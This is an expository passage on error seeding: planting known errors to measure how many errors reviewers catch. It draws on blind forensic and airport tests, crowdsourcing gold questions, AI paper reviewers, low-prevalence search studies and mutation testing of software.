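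An audit is meant to estimate how many natural errors remain, so it is safer to finalize the planted errors before any reviewer sees them and to keep the easy ones. Recording each error's type and expected difficulty beforehand also lets auditors calculate separate catch rates later.

### Hiding the errors

Reviewers who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. In 1977, a national study in the United States sent forensic laboratories two sets of samples, one announced as a test and one disguised as routine work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratories made more misses and more false alarms on the disguised samples. Most tests of forensic analysts are still open, and analysts can usually recognize them from the packaging and paperwork.

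The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began adding disguised tests to its normal work in September 2015. It started with blood samples from suspected drunk drivers, then extended the programme to drugs and firearms that December, and later to DNA, fingerprints and digital evidence. A separate quality division prepares the tests, so nobody involved in the analysis knows the answers.

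For a blood test, the division buys vials with a known alcohol concentration and removes the supplier's labels. It puts them in the kit that police officers use and invents a suspect with a name, a date of birth, an address and a Texas driving licence. The case number comes from the police department's records system. Staff take the evidence to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence. Blood kits then go to the laboratory automatically, but most other kinds of evidence need a request for analysis. Analysts can see who made the request, so the division submits it in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this.

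Between 2015 and 2018 the Houston Forensic Science Center submitted 973 disguised samples and completed 901. Analysts recognised only 51 as tests, though the true number may be higher, since an analyst could suspect a test without mentioning it. When the programme expanded, the laboratory announced that analysts in three sections no longer knew whether they were working on a real case or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). Not knowing may have made them more careful with everything. If so, the tests measure how well analysts work under such a programme, which is what the laboratory needs to know as long as the programme continues.

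The disguised tests also need to include cases with nothing to find. Otherwise analysts could learn that a certain kind of sample is always positive, and the laboratory couldn't measure false alarms. According to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, 89 of the laboratory's first 317 blood tests used samples with no alcohol.

Hiding a test from the analyst also makes it easier for the organisers to lose track of it. When the quality division sends in bullets from several guns, it marks them with an ultraviolet pen to tell later which gun fired which bullet. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (*Blind testing in firearms*, 2022) had to drop 12 comparisons because someone had forgotten to add the mark or it had rubbed off.

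Companies that pay large numbers of people online to label data have also long used hidden tests. They judge each worker by mixing in "gold" questions whose answers they already know. Experts usually have to write the answers and workers have to be paid for answering, so the set tends to be small, and workers who compare notes can learn to recognise it. In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson and colleagues proposed generating these questions automatically by altering correct records to imitate workers' common mistakes. Workers who answered one wrongly got an explanation, so the questions also served as training.

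Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application, describes a changing set of test questions. The system uses workers' answers, and how accurate each worker is, to pick new questions, and it retires those that are old or too subjective. This makes the questions harder to recognise, but it probably favours questions on which good workers agree, which are likely to be easier than average. Some researchers show the test questions openly instead. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, this improved the accuracy of the boxes that workers drew around objects in pictures by 7%. Showing the questions is a good way to train people, but it can't measure what they miss when they aren't being tested.

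AI reviewers can pick up clues from the files, so Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. A model might also have been trained on the original version of a published paper, which could help it detect the change, so Xi and colleagues used only papers that first appeared after January 2025. Litvak has published the altered papers with the list of errors, and acknowledges that they are therefore no longer useful as a test.

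### What counts as a catch

The strictest common rule requires the reviewer to name the error. Litvak used a language model to judge whether any of a system's comments described the planted error precisely. The first attempts at automatic matching were too crude, and Litvak checked only a few of the later judgements. Vague comments are the main difficulty. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer who asks for more discussion of whether the results generalise. A lenient judge could credit this reviewer with noticing a specific claim that the experiments don't support. Nguyen and colleagues guard against this by requiring the comment to quote the altered passage and explain the planted error.

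Another rule is that the reviewer must mark the right passage. Xi and colleagues counted an error as caught if an excerpt the reviewer returned was similar enough to the altered text, or if a language model judged that the two corresponded. This method agreed well with human judgement, recognising 62 of the 63 catches and wrongly adding 6 among 253 cases on which two people agreed. But a reviewer could get credit for every error by marking the whole paper, so the researchers allowed at most ten short excerpts, ranked by importance. GPT-5 caught 9.0% of the errors when only its first excerpt counted, 19.2% with the first three and 39.1% with all ten. Marking also doesn't work well for deletions like Litvak's, which leave no wrong text to mark.

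The loosest scoring rule counts a planted error as caught if the reviewer says that something is wrong, even without identifying the error. In Mahmud's study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of faulty chip designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty, but its explanation identified the actual fault in only 41%. The AI judges that checked these explanations rated those from their own company's models more favourably, in one case by up to 9 percentage points.

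Dycke and Gurevych looked only for an effect on the review as a whole. They compared AI reviews of the original and the damaged paper to see whether the damaged one got a lower score, a more negative tone or more comments about its reasoning. On average they found no significant difference. This method is fair to reviewers who may leave out a flaw they noticed because space is limited, but it can't show which errors they caught. It also requires controls, so Dycke and Gurevych made harmless edits too, such as switching between American and British spelling. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports 391 damaging and 540 harmless versions in the later form of this dataset, and notes that AI reviewers also reacted to irrelevant changes in wording.

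Scorers also need a rule for "don't know" answers, because counting them as misses can make a perfect record look poor. Houston's firearms examiners gave no wrong answers in 51 disguised cases. But of the 558 comparisons and other determinations for which the laboratory knew whether the items matched, they called 225 inconclusive. For items from different guns, they gave this answer 74% of the time. The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as satisfactory, partly because it deliberately includes bullets with poor markings.

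False alarms can change the result just as much. In *SciReview*, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the planted errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified the whole review. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven leaderboard entries made 3,641 in total, but nobody checked how many of the comments that matched no planted error were correct. Litvak's test therefore gives a catch rate but not a seeding estimate, which also requires the number of natural errors the reviewer found.

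### Removing the errors afterwards

The easiest way to keep planted errors out of the original is to plant them only in a copy. The organisers give the copy to the reviewer, then transfer any valid corrections of natural errors to the original. If they have to plant errors in the working version, they need a record of exactly what they changed. Chen and colleagues tested their reversed bug fixes in both directions, confirming that undoing each change restored the earlier file exactly.

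The record also has to cover anywhere the errors might spread. Houston's quality division keeps its mock cartridge cases out of the national ballistics database. It restricts its fingerprint tests to property and nonviolent crimes, because examiners search for prints from those crimes only in a local database, where staff members' fingerprints are stored under invented names. A search of the state and federal databases would match the prints to the laboratory's own employees.

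## Deciding how often to plant: rare errors are missed more

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people miss a larger share of the things they seldom see. A reviewer may therefore catch more errors in heavily seeded work than in ordinary work. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. (Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error. In most of the experiments, people searched pictures for a "target", such as a weapon, instead of an error.)

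Suppose 1,000 answers include 10 flawed ones, and someone adds 100 more flawed answers. Prevalence rises from 1% to 10%. The reviewer should then also catch more of the 10 natural flaws, so the seeding estimate for that batch may still be sound. But the measured catch rate will be too high for later batches that contain no planted errors. If a reviewer catches 88% of errors when they are common but only 70% when they are rare, and finds 70 errors in ordinary work, the higher rate implies that about 10 errors remain, when there are actually 30.

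### How much rarity raises the miss rate

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in cluttered displays somewhat like airport X-ray images. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists later studies that found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

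Wolfe and a larger group repeated the experiment in 2007 with simulated baggage X-rays and tried to eliminate the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they made seven attempts, including having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly and mixing in more common targets. The only one that helped was using short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that across this and similar work, miss rates rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare.

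Training doesn't remove the effect either. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained US airport screeners, and a short period of frequent targets again made the screeners more willing to report a threat afterwards. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners took an hour-long test twice, once with a prohibited item in every second bag and once with one in every eighth. At the lower rate they caught fewer items and raised fewer false alarms. The screeners knew the rate beforehand, but the gap in false alarms still widened between the first 20 minutes and the next 20. A short test can therefore end before reviewers have adjusted to how common the errors are.

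The most useful study for anyone planning to plant errors is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, which added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half of the planted mammograms showed a cancer, but they raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

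The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, where half of the mammograms showed cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were caught by all six radiologists in the later session, and each of the other eight was caught by at least one of them. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, but that difference could be due to chance.

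The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since one was a job and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. That seems right, but a radiologist at work also has interruptions and a queue of cases, and comparing the two settings can't separate their effects from the effect of rarity.

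Reviewers are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players caught those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of this gap may be because the rare ones were harder to see. But detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), which would be unlikely if frequency didn't matter.

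This creates a problem even within a single seeded batch. If someone plants 50 wrong numbers and no unsupported claims, the reviewer may get better at noticing wrong numbers but not unsupported claims. The planting then raises the catch rate for only some of the natural errors, so the estimated total will be too low.

Very heavy planting can also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes a study in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms than usual, although they did not answer "yes" any faster.

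### Why people miss rare targets

One explanation is that when targets are rare, people adopt a stricter threshold: they want more evidence before they report something suspicious. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1–30% of displays and one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rarer, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably.

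That average is probably somewhat too large. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only their striking results. The average also leaves out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because their data were not available. Caruso and colleagues think the differences between studies are more likely real than caused by selective publication, and the shift is large enough that some exaggeration wouldn't change the conclusion.

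Another explanation is that after many displays without a target, people give up sooner, before they reach the target when there is one. People say "no" faster when targets are rare, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence that they look at fewer objects in each display. However, in the 2007 experiments Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too quickly, and miss rates stayed high. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also disputes this explanation for displays that change while people are searching them.

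People may also see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this with 20 young adults who searched for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools each group missed.

| Displays with a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed |
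|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't affect the miss rate when people can correct themselves. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real effect.

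Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found limits to the remedy in a 2009 paper, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. Slips of the hand also probably don't explain the mammography result, because Evans's radiologists had to file a report and mark the location of anything they found. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while people in their experiment took less than three seconds per display.

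Reviewers who write a comment on each error in a report are in much the same position as the radiologists, while those who click "approve" or "reject" on hundreds of short answers are closer to Fleck and Mitroff's students. Giving the second group a button to undo their last click would be a simple precaution.

### A worked example of a stricter threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to calculate the effect of changing a reviewer's threshold. Suppose we can score how suspicious each item seems to the reviewer. For sound items, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For flawed items, the curve has the same width but its mean is *d*′, which measures the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer flags every item that scores above a threshold *x*.

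If a share *p* of the items are flawed, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should set the threshold at

*x* = *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′

For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2, this gives:

| Prevalence | Best threshold | Flawed items missed | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling flawed items from sound ones in every row, but the miss rate goes from 16% to 90%.

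The threshold in the last row minimizes total mistakes, even though the reviewer misses most of the errors. Among 10,000 items, 100 of them flawed, this reviewer misses about 90 and raises about 5 false alarms, for about 95 mistakes. With the threshold left at 1.00, the reviewer would miss only 16 but raise about 1,570 false alarms. Passing every item unread would produce 100 mistakes, only about 5 more than the "best" threshold. Accuracy is therefore a poor goal when errors are rare and missing one is much worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold at 1% prevalence is again 1.00.

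Real reviewers shift their threshold less than they should under this model. In Fleck and Mitroff's group that couldn't make corrections, the misses and false alarms imply a *d*′ of about 3.7 at all three rates, so the students' sensitivity hardly changed. With that sensitivity, they should have raised their threshold by 1.04 between 50% and 2% prevalence. They raised it by about 0.78, or three quarters as much, though these figures are rough because there were so few false alarms. But if Fleck and Mitroff are right, many of the misses were slips of the hand. Slips can produce the same pattern of misses and false alarms as a stricter threshold, so we can't tell the two apart with this calculation.

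The mammography results fit the model less well. If the radiologists had only become stricter about what they flagged, their false alarm rate should have fallen from 27% to about 10% as their miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. The false alarm rate in the clinic was 20%. That figure comes from just 50 clear mammograms and could easily be off by ten points, but the radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly.

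Another weakness is the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, recommend a different measure for baggage, which treats the curve for harmless bags as 0.6 times as wide as the curve for bags with a prohibited item. Buser's experiment gave a similar figure, 0.65. If the widths are assumed to be equal, her screeners seem to have become better at detecting threats when threats were rarer, which she considers implausible. Because of these weaknesses, the table above can't be expected to predict a real reviewer's miss rate.

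### Fictional weapons and covert tests at airports

Many airports plant errors in routine baggage screening. Their X-ray machines use Threat Image Projection (TIP), which adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, they check the bag again without it. Airports use TIP to measure each screener's catch rate, but also to make threats less rare and keep screeners motivated.

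Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods at one European airport, using nearly 1.2 million projected threats, seen by 728 screeners over four years, and 1,184 covert tests.

Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected threats. That larger share rose over the four years, but averaged below 90% for the first two and a half. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real ones. If the rates were 90% for projected threats and 79% for real ones, the detectability ratio would be about 0.88, and the true miss rate would be 21% instead of 10%.

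Prevalence probably doesn't explain much of this gap, since screeners look for both kinds of threat in the same stream of bags. A more likely reason is that the projected images are easier. The software puts threats in random positions, which can leave visible flaws. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one airport considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Screeners may also have learned to recognise them. Each set held about 1,000 images, showing each object from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

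The covert tests aren't a sample of natural threats either, because the airport's staff chose the items and decided how well to hide them. The odds of a catch in the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest, so the 79% average depends on how many tests of each kind the airport ran.

TIP is better for comparing screeners than for measuring what they miss. In Buser and colleagues' data, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score. An earlier study of two other data sets found a modest correlation (0.31) in one and none in the other. Ranking screeners with minimal reliability took about 100 planted threats per screener, and 189 by the end of the four years, when most scores were high and close together.

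Covert tests in the United States have given much worse results. As inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, Roth (2016) told Congress in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* that the latest tests at airport checkpoints were troubling. Senator John Hoeven cited media reports of a failure rate above 90%. That figure isn't comparable to a TIP score, because the government kept the details secret and the tests Roth described covered detection software as well as screeners. A national comparison would have been difficult anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that airports submit complete TIP results to the national database, and the agency in charge agreed (GAO, 2016).

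### When rarity has the opposite effect

People sometimes respond to rarity by widening their idea of what counts as a target. Levari and colleagues (2018) called this prevalence-induced concept change. They had people sort items one at a time into categories that shaded into each other. When examples of one category became rarer, people began to include in it borderline items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who did this would raise more false alarms, whereas the low-prevalence effect would lead to more misses.

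Feedback seems to determine which of the two happens. Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that people sorting items widened the rare category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended this to visual search. In two experiments, people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who got feedback after each answer missed more Ts when Ts were rarer. Another 98 people, who got no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when Ts were rarer.

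Cox's explanation is that feedback makes it obvious that targets are rare. Without feedback, people who keep answering "no" may suspect they are overlooking something, so they become less strict.

Fleck and Mitroff's students also got no feedback, yet their misses tripled. But they had been told how common the targets would be, so they had no reason to doubt a long run of empty displays. Their targets were also much rarer, at 2% of displays compared with Cox's 20%. The radiologists in the mammography study knew from experience that few screening mammograms show cancer. People's beliefs about the rate may therefore matter more than feedback.

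The combined evidence fits this, although not precisely. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increased the shift in threshold by about 0.97 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86). Feedback only at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all the results on it came from a single publication. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how much people miss in jobs where feedback is slow or absent.

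Most people who check documents have such jobs, since they seldom find out which errors they missed. Rare errors could lead them to miss more or to raise more false alarms, depending partly on what they have been told. Telling them that a document contains planted errors changes what they expect, even if they aren't told how many.

It is uncertain how far this applies to written work. The searches that Caruso and colleagues analysed used letters, shapes, everyday objects, baggage and medical images, and none involved finding errors in text, code or AI output. Reading an argument takes longer than scanning a picture, and the errors are more varied. It would be a mistake to use the rise from 7% to 30% to correct a miss rate for proofreaders.

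It is even less clear that this applies to AI reviewers. A model that receives each document in a separate session can't learn from earlier documents that errors are rare, although its instructions might say so. In the experiment on prompt framing described earlier, telling GPT-5.4 the correct number of errors in a passage hardly affected its score for finding the right ones. But that experiment tested only one model on one task, and it didn't vary how common errors actually were.

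### Choosing a planting rate

The safest design is to plant errors about as rarely as they occur naturally, as Evans and colleagues did. If *N* ordinary items have a natural prevalence of *p*, and we want prevalence to stay at or below *P*, the number of flawed items we can add is

*n* = *N*(*P* − *p*)/(1 − *P*)

If 1% of items naturally contain errors and the limit is 2%, this allows one planted item for every 98 ordinary ones. Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within 10 points takes 96 planted errors, which would have to be spread over about 9,400 ordinary items. That is practical for a company that checks thousands of AI answers a week, but not for an editor with one manuscript.

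The formula also needs the natural prevalence, which is unknown at the start. A small pilot can provide a rough figure, and the organisers can lower the planting rate if errors turn out to be rarer than they thought. The Airport Scanner results suggest planting each kind of error at close to its own natural frequency, although there will then be too few errors of the rarest kinds to measure those kinds separately.

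When planting at the natural rate would take too long, the organisers can measure the miss rate at several higher rates and extrapolate. A straight line through the percentages is a poor way to do this. In the signal detection model, the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds that an item is sound, so a better line is

*z*(miss rate) = *a* + *b* × ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)

Here *z* converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. In the 2005 experiment, people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 16% at 10%. These give *z* values of −1.48 and −0.99, and the logarithms are 0 and 2.20, so *b* is about 0.22. At 1% prevalence the logarithm is 4.60, which gives a *z* of about −0.47 and a predicted miss rate of 32%. The true figure was 30%. The same calculation works about as well for Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections:

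| Experiment | Predicted by a straight line through percentages | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 1% prevalence | 18% | 32% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, 2% prevalence | 21% | 29% | 31% |

The formula has worked in two similar picture searches, but that doesn't prove it works for documents. It also needs a lot of data. If the 7% and 16% had each come from 100 planted errors, the 95% range for the miss rate at 1% prevalence would run from about 11% to 61%. One of the measured rates should therefore be as close to the natural rate as is practical, and each session should be long enough for reviewers to get used to the new rate.

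The remaining option is to reduce the effect itself by breaking up long stretches of ordinary work with short bursts in which errors are frequent and reviewers get immediate feedback. After a burst, people stay more willing to report a target even when targets are rare again, but they also raise more false alarms, which somebody has to check. The organisers should leave the errors in the bursts out of the measured catch rate, because reviewers find those under easier conditions. The rate for the ordinary stretches then applies to normal work only if the bursts continue after the audit. Planting extra cases isn't always the best use of reviewers' time. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

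## Whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones: evidence from software

A seeding estimate is only as good as the detectability ratio behind it, and software testers have been trying to measure that ratio for longer than anyone else. When programmers repair a fault, the project's history keeps the code from before and after the repair. Researchers can restore the fault, plant artificial ones in the same code, and compare how often the same tests catch each kind. (Testers call the restored faults "real faults". They are natural errors in the sense used so far.)

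A test runs code on a chosen input and checks the result, and a test suite is a collection of tests. A suite catches a fault if the fault makes at least one test fail. Running code is very different from reading it, so these results may not apply to reviewers.

### Mutants and the two hypotheses behind them

Most of the artificial faults in this research are mutants. A tool makes each one by applying a fixed rule to one place in the code. In this example, the first line is the original and the second is the mutant:

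```
if age >= 18: sell_ticket()
if age > 18: sell_ticket()
```

A test with a buyer aged 12 or 30 gives the same result for both lines. Only a test with a buyer aged exactly 18 catches the mutant. A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it catches.

Natural faults often affect several lines and need complicated repairs, so it isn't obvious why small planted changes should stand in for them. Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, describe the two hypotheses testers rely on. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers usually write nearly correct code that a few small changes would fix. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch many simple faults will also catch complex ones in the same code.

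Neither hypothesis implies equal catch rates. Even if the coupling effect holds perfectly, a suite that catches 60% of mutants could catch 40% or 90% of natural faults. This difference matters a great deal for a seeding estimate, which assumes the two rates are equal. It doesn't matter much when mutants are used to find gaps in a test suite, their usual purpose, because the tester writes a new test to catch each mutant that gets through.

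### Three meanings of "representative"

People who call planted faults representative may mean that they look like natural faults, that tests or reviewers catch both kinds at the same rate, or that test suites or reviewers rank in the same order on both kinds. Planted faults can be representative in one of these ways but not the others.

Suppose three reviewers catch 90%, 80% and 70% of the planted errors in a document, but only 45%, 40% and 35% of the natural ones. Their catch rates on planted errors put them in the right order, but the detectability ratio is 0.5, so each seeding estimate will be half the true number of natural errors. If the reviewers had instead caught 70%, 80% and 90% of the natural errors, their catch rates on planted errors would have the right average but put them in reverse order.

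Looks can mislead too. Chen and colleagues' AI coding agents repaired far fewer of the most realistic artificial bugs than of the natural ones.

A seeding estimate requires reviewers to catch planted and natural errors at the same rate. If an organisation only wants to choose its best reviewer, the rates can differ as long as planted errors rank the reviewers correctly. The appearance of planted errors affects a seeding estimate only indirectly, because reviewers might notice an odd-looking error more easily or recognise it as planted.

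### How hard each kind of fault is to catch

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, directly tested the assumptions behind seeding. They took 17 Pascal programs that programmers had written independently to do the same job, and planted errors one at a time to make 408 faulty versions. They measured how hard each error was to find by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed.

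Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to extremely hard to find. This shared range does not show that the two kinds are about equally hard to find, although *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a summary of the experiment, takes it as support for that assumption. If 80% of the planted errors were easy and 80% of the natural ones were hard, both kinds would still cover the whole range, but the detectability ratio would be far below 1.

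The experiment contradicted two other assumptions. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so planting the right mix of types doesn't guarantee the right mix of difficulty. And a planted error occasionally repaired a natural one. In the ticket example, if a programmer had mistakenly written ">" when 18-year-olds were supposed to get in, a rule that replaces ">" with ">=" would fix the program. The organisers would record a miss when nobody reported the change, and the program would have one fewer natural error.

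Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared catch rates. Their main program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had about 5,900 lines and 38 known natural faults, most of which developers had corrected during testing and use. The other seven programs were much smaller, and ten people had written their artificial faults by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible.

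Andrews and colleagues then made mutants of all eight programs by changing a whole number, swapping an operator, reversing a decision or deleting a statement. For each program they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a large pool. They left out any mutant that no test in the pool could catch, assuming it didn't change what the program did. The table shows the average catch rates.

| Program | Faults other than mutants | Mutants caught | Other faults caught |
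|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 natural | 75% | 77% |
| Replace | 32 planted by hand | 93% | 67% |
| Printtokens | 7 planted by hand | 97% | 63% |
| Printtokens2 | 10 planted by hand | 99% | 93% |
| Schedule | 9 planted by hand | 96% | 66% |
| Schedule2 | 10 planted by hand | 96% | 63% |
| Tcas | 41 planted by hand | 90% | 79% |
| Totinfo | 23 planted by hand | 99% | 89% |

For Space, the detectability ratio is about 1.02, very close to the ideal of 1. An average test suite caught about 29 of the 38 natural faults. Dividing 29 by the 75% catch rate for mutants gives an estimate of 39 natural faults in total.

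A seeding estimate usually concerns one suite, however, and individual suites varied. Four fifths of them caught between 71% and 82% of the natural faults, but the worst caught only 53% (20 of 38). Every suite caught at least 65% of the mutants, so the worst suite's estimate of the total number of natural faults could not have been higher than about 31, which is at least 7 too low.

In the other seven programs, test suites caught a smaller share of the hand-planted faults than of the mutants, by an average of 22 percentage points. Andrews and colleagues concluded that hand-planted faults are harder to catch than natural ones. The comparison is indirect, because no program had both natural and hand-planted faults. But a single test from the pool caught on average 14% of the natural faults in Space and only 3.5% of the hand-planted faults in the seven small programs. Weaker tests can't explain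 this, since single tests generally caught a larger share of the mutants in those programs than in Space.

The better explanation is how the original researchers chose the faults. They discarded about 38% of those suggested to them because 350 or more tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. The result is therefore about faults filtered for difficulty, as Litvak's errors in psychology papers were. It doesn't show that people plant harder faults when nobody filters them.

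The good result for mutants also comes from one program, Space. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports that Namin and Kakarla later studied Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between test suites' catch rates for mutants and for natural faults. The two findings can both be right, because Andrews and colleagues compared averages over thousands of suites, while a correlation measures whether suites that catch more mutants also catch more natural faults.

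### Natural faults that no mutant represents

Just and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines. In the programs' histories, they found 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept a fix only if the code still compiled, a test could reproduce the fault, and they could separate the repair from unrelated changes. That left 357 natural faults, which became a widely used collection called Defects4J. They also generated about 230,000 mutants.

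When developers fix a bug, they usually add a test that would have caught it. Just and colleagues compared the test suite with and without this test. If the added test caught a mutant that the older tests had missed, they counted the natural fault as coupled to that mutant. By this measure, 262 of 357 faults (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant.

Part of this link arises because some of the new tests ran code that no earlier test had run, so they were almost bound to catch some mutants there, and 94% of them did. Among new tests that only ran code the older tests already covered, 59% caught another mutant, and they caught about two on average. So only a few mutants are relevant to most natural faults.

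The researchers examined the other 95 faults by hand. Better rules could have imitated 32 of them. In one, the programmer had searched for the first full stop in a name when the program needed the last. In others, two pieces of information were in the wrong order. For the remaining 63 faults, or nearly 18% of the total, they could find no suitable rule:

| Kind of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 |
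| Extra code that should not be there | 7 |
| Call to a similar but wrong part of the program | 5 |
| Fault that depends on the surrounding code | 4 |
| Numerical error, such as rounding to zero | 4 |
| Broken assumption about how other code works | 3 |
| One specific wrong value | 3 |

One of the numerical faults was in a check for whether either of two numbers was zero. The programmer had tested whether their product was zero. This works in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer can round the product of two extremely small numbers down to zero. One of the wrong values was in a list of codes for accented letters, where Ë had the code for Ê. A standard rule might replace the code with an empty string, but it wouldn't produce that mix-up.

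Natural faults that mutants can't imitate can make a seeding estimate of the remaining faults too low, even when a test suite catches every mutant. Suppose such a suite also catches every natural fault that mutants can imitate and half of the 18% that they can't. The estimate would be that no faults remain, but the suite would have missed about 9% of the natural faults.

The true share without a matching mutant may be higher, because developers had noticed all 357 faults, recorded them and reproduced them with a test. Andrews and colleagues' natural faults have the same limitation.

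### Whether mutants rank test suites correctly

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 more test suites with three automatic tools. Suites that caught a natural fault tended to have higher mutation scores than suites that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. They concluded that mutants can replace natural faults for comparing test suites.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this comparison did not account for the number of tests in each suite. A suite with 1,000 tests will usually catch more mutants and more natural faults than one with 100, just as a reviewer with a day will find more errors, both planted and natural, than one with an hour. The two catch rates would therefore rise together even if mutants had no special connection with natural faults.

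The study used 231 of the Defects4J faults and 68 natural faults from four C programs. Among suites of different sizes, most correlations between the mutation score and catching the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among 10,000 suites of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. The pattern was similar in Java and C.

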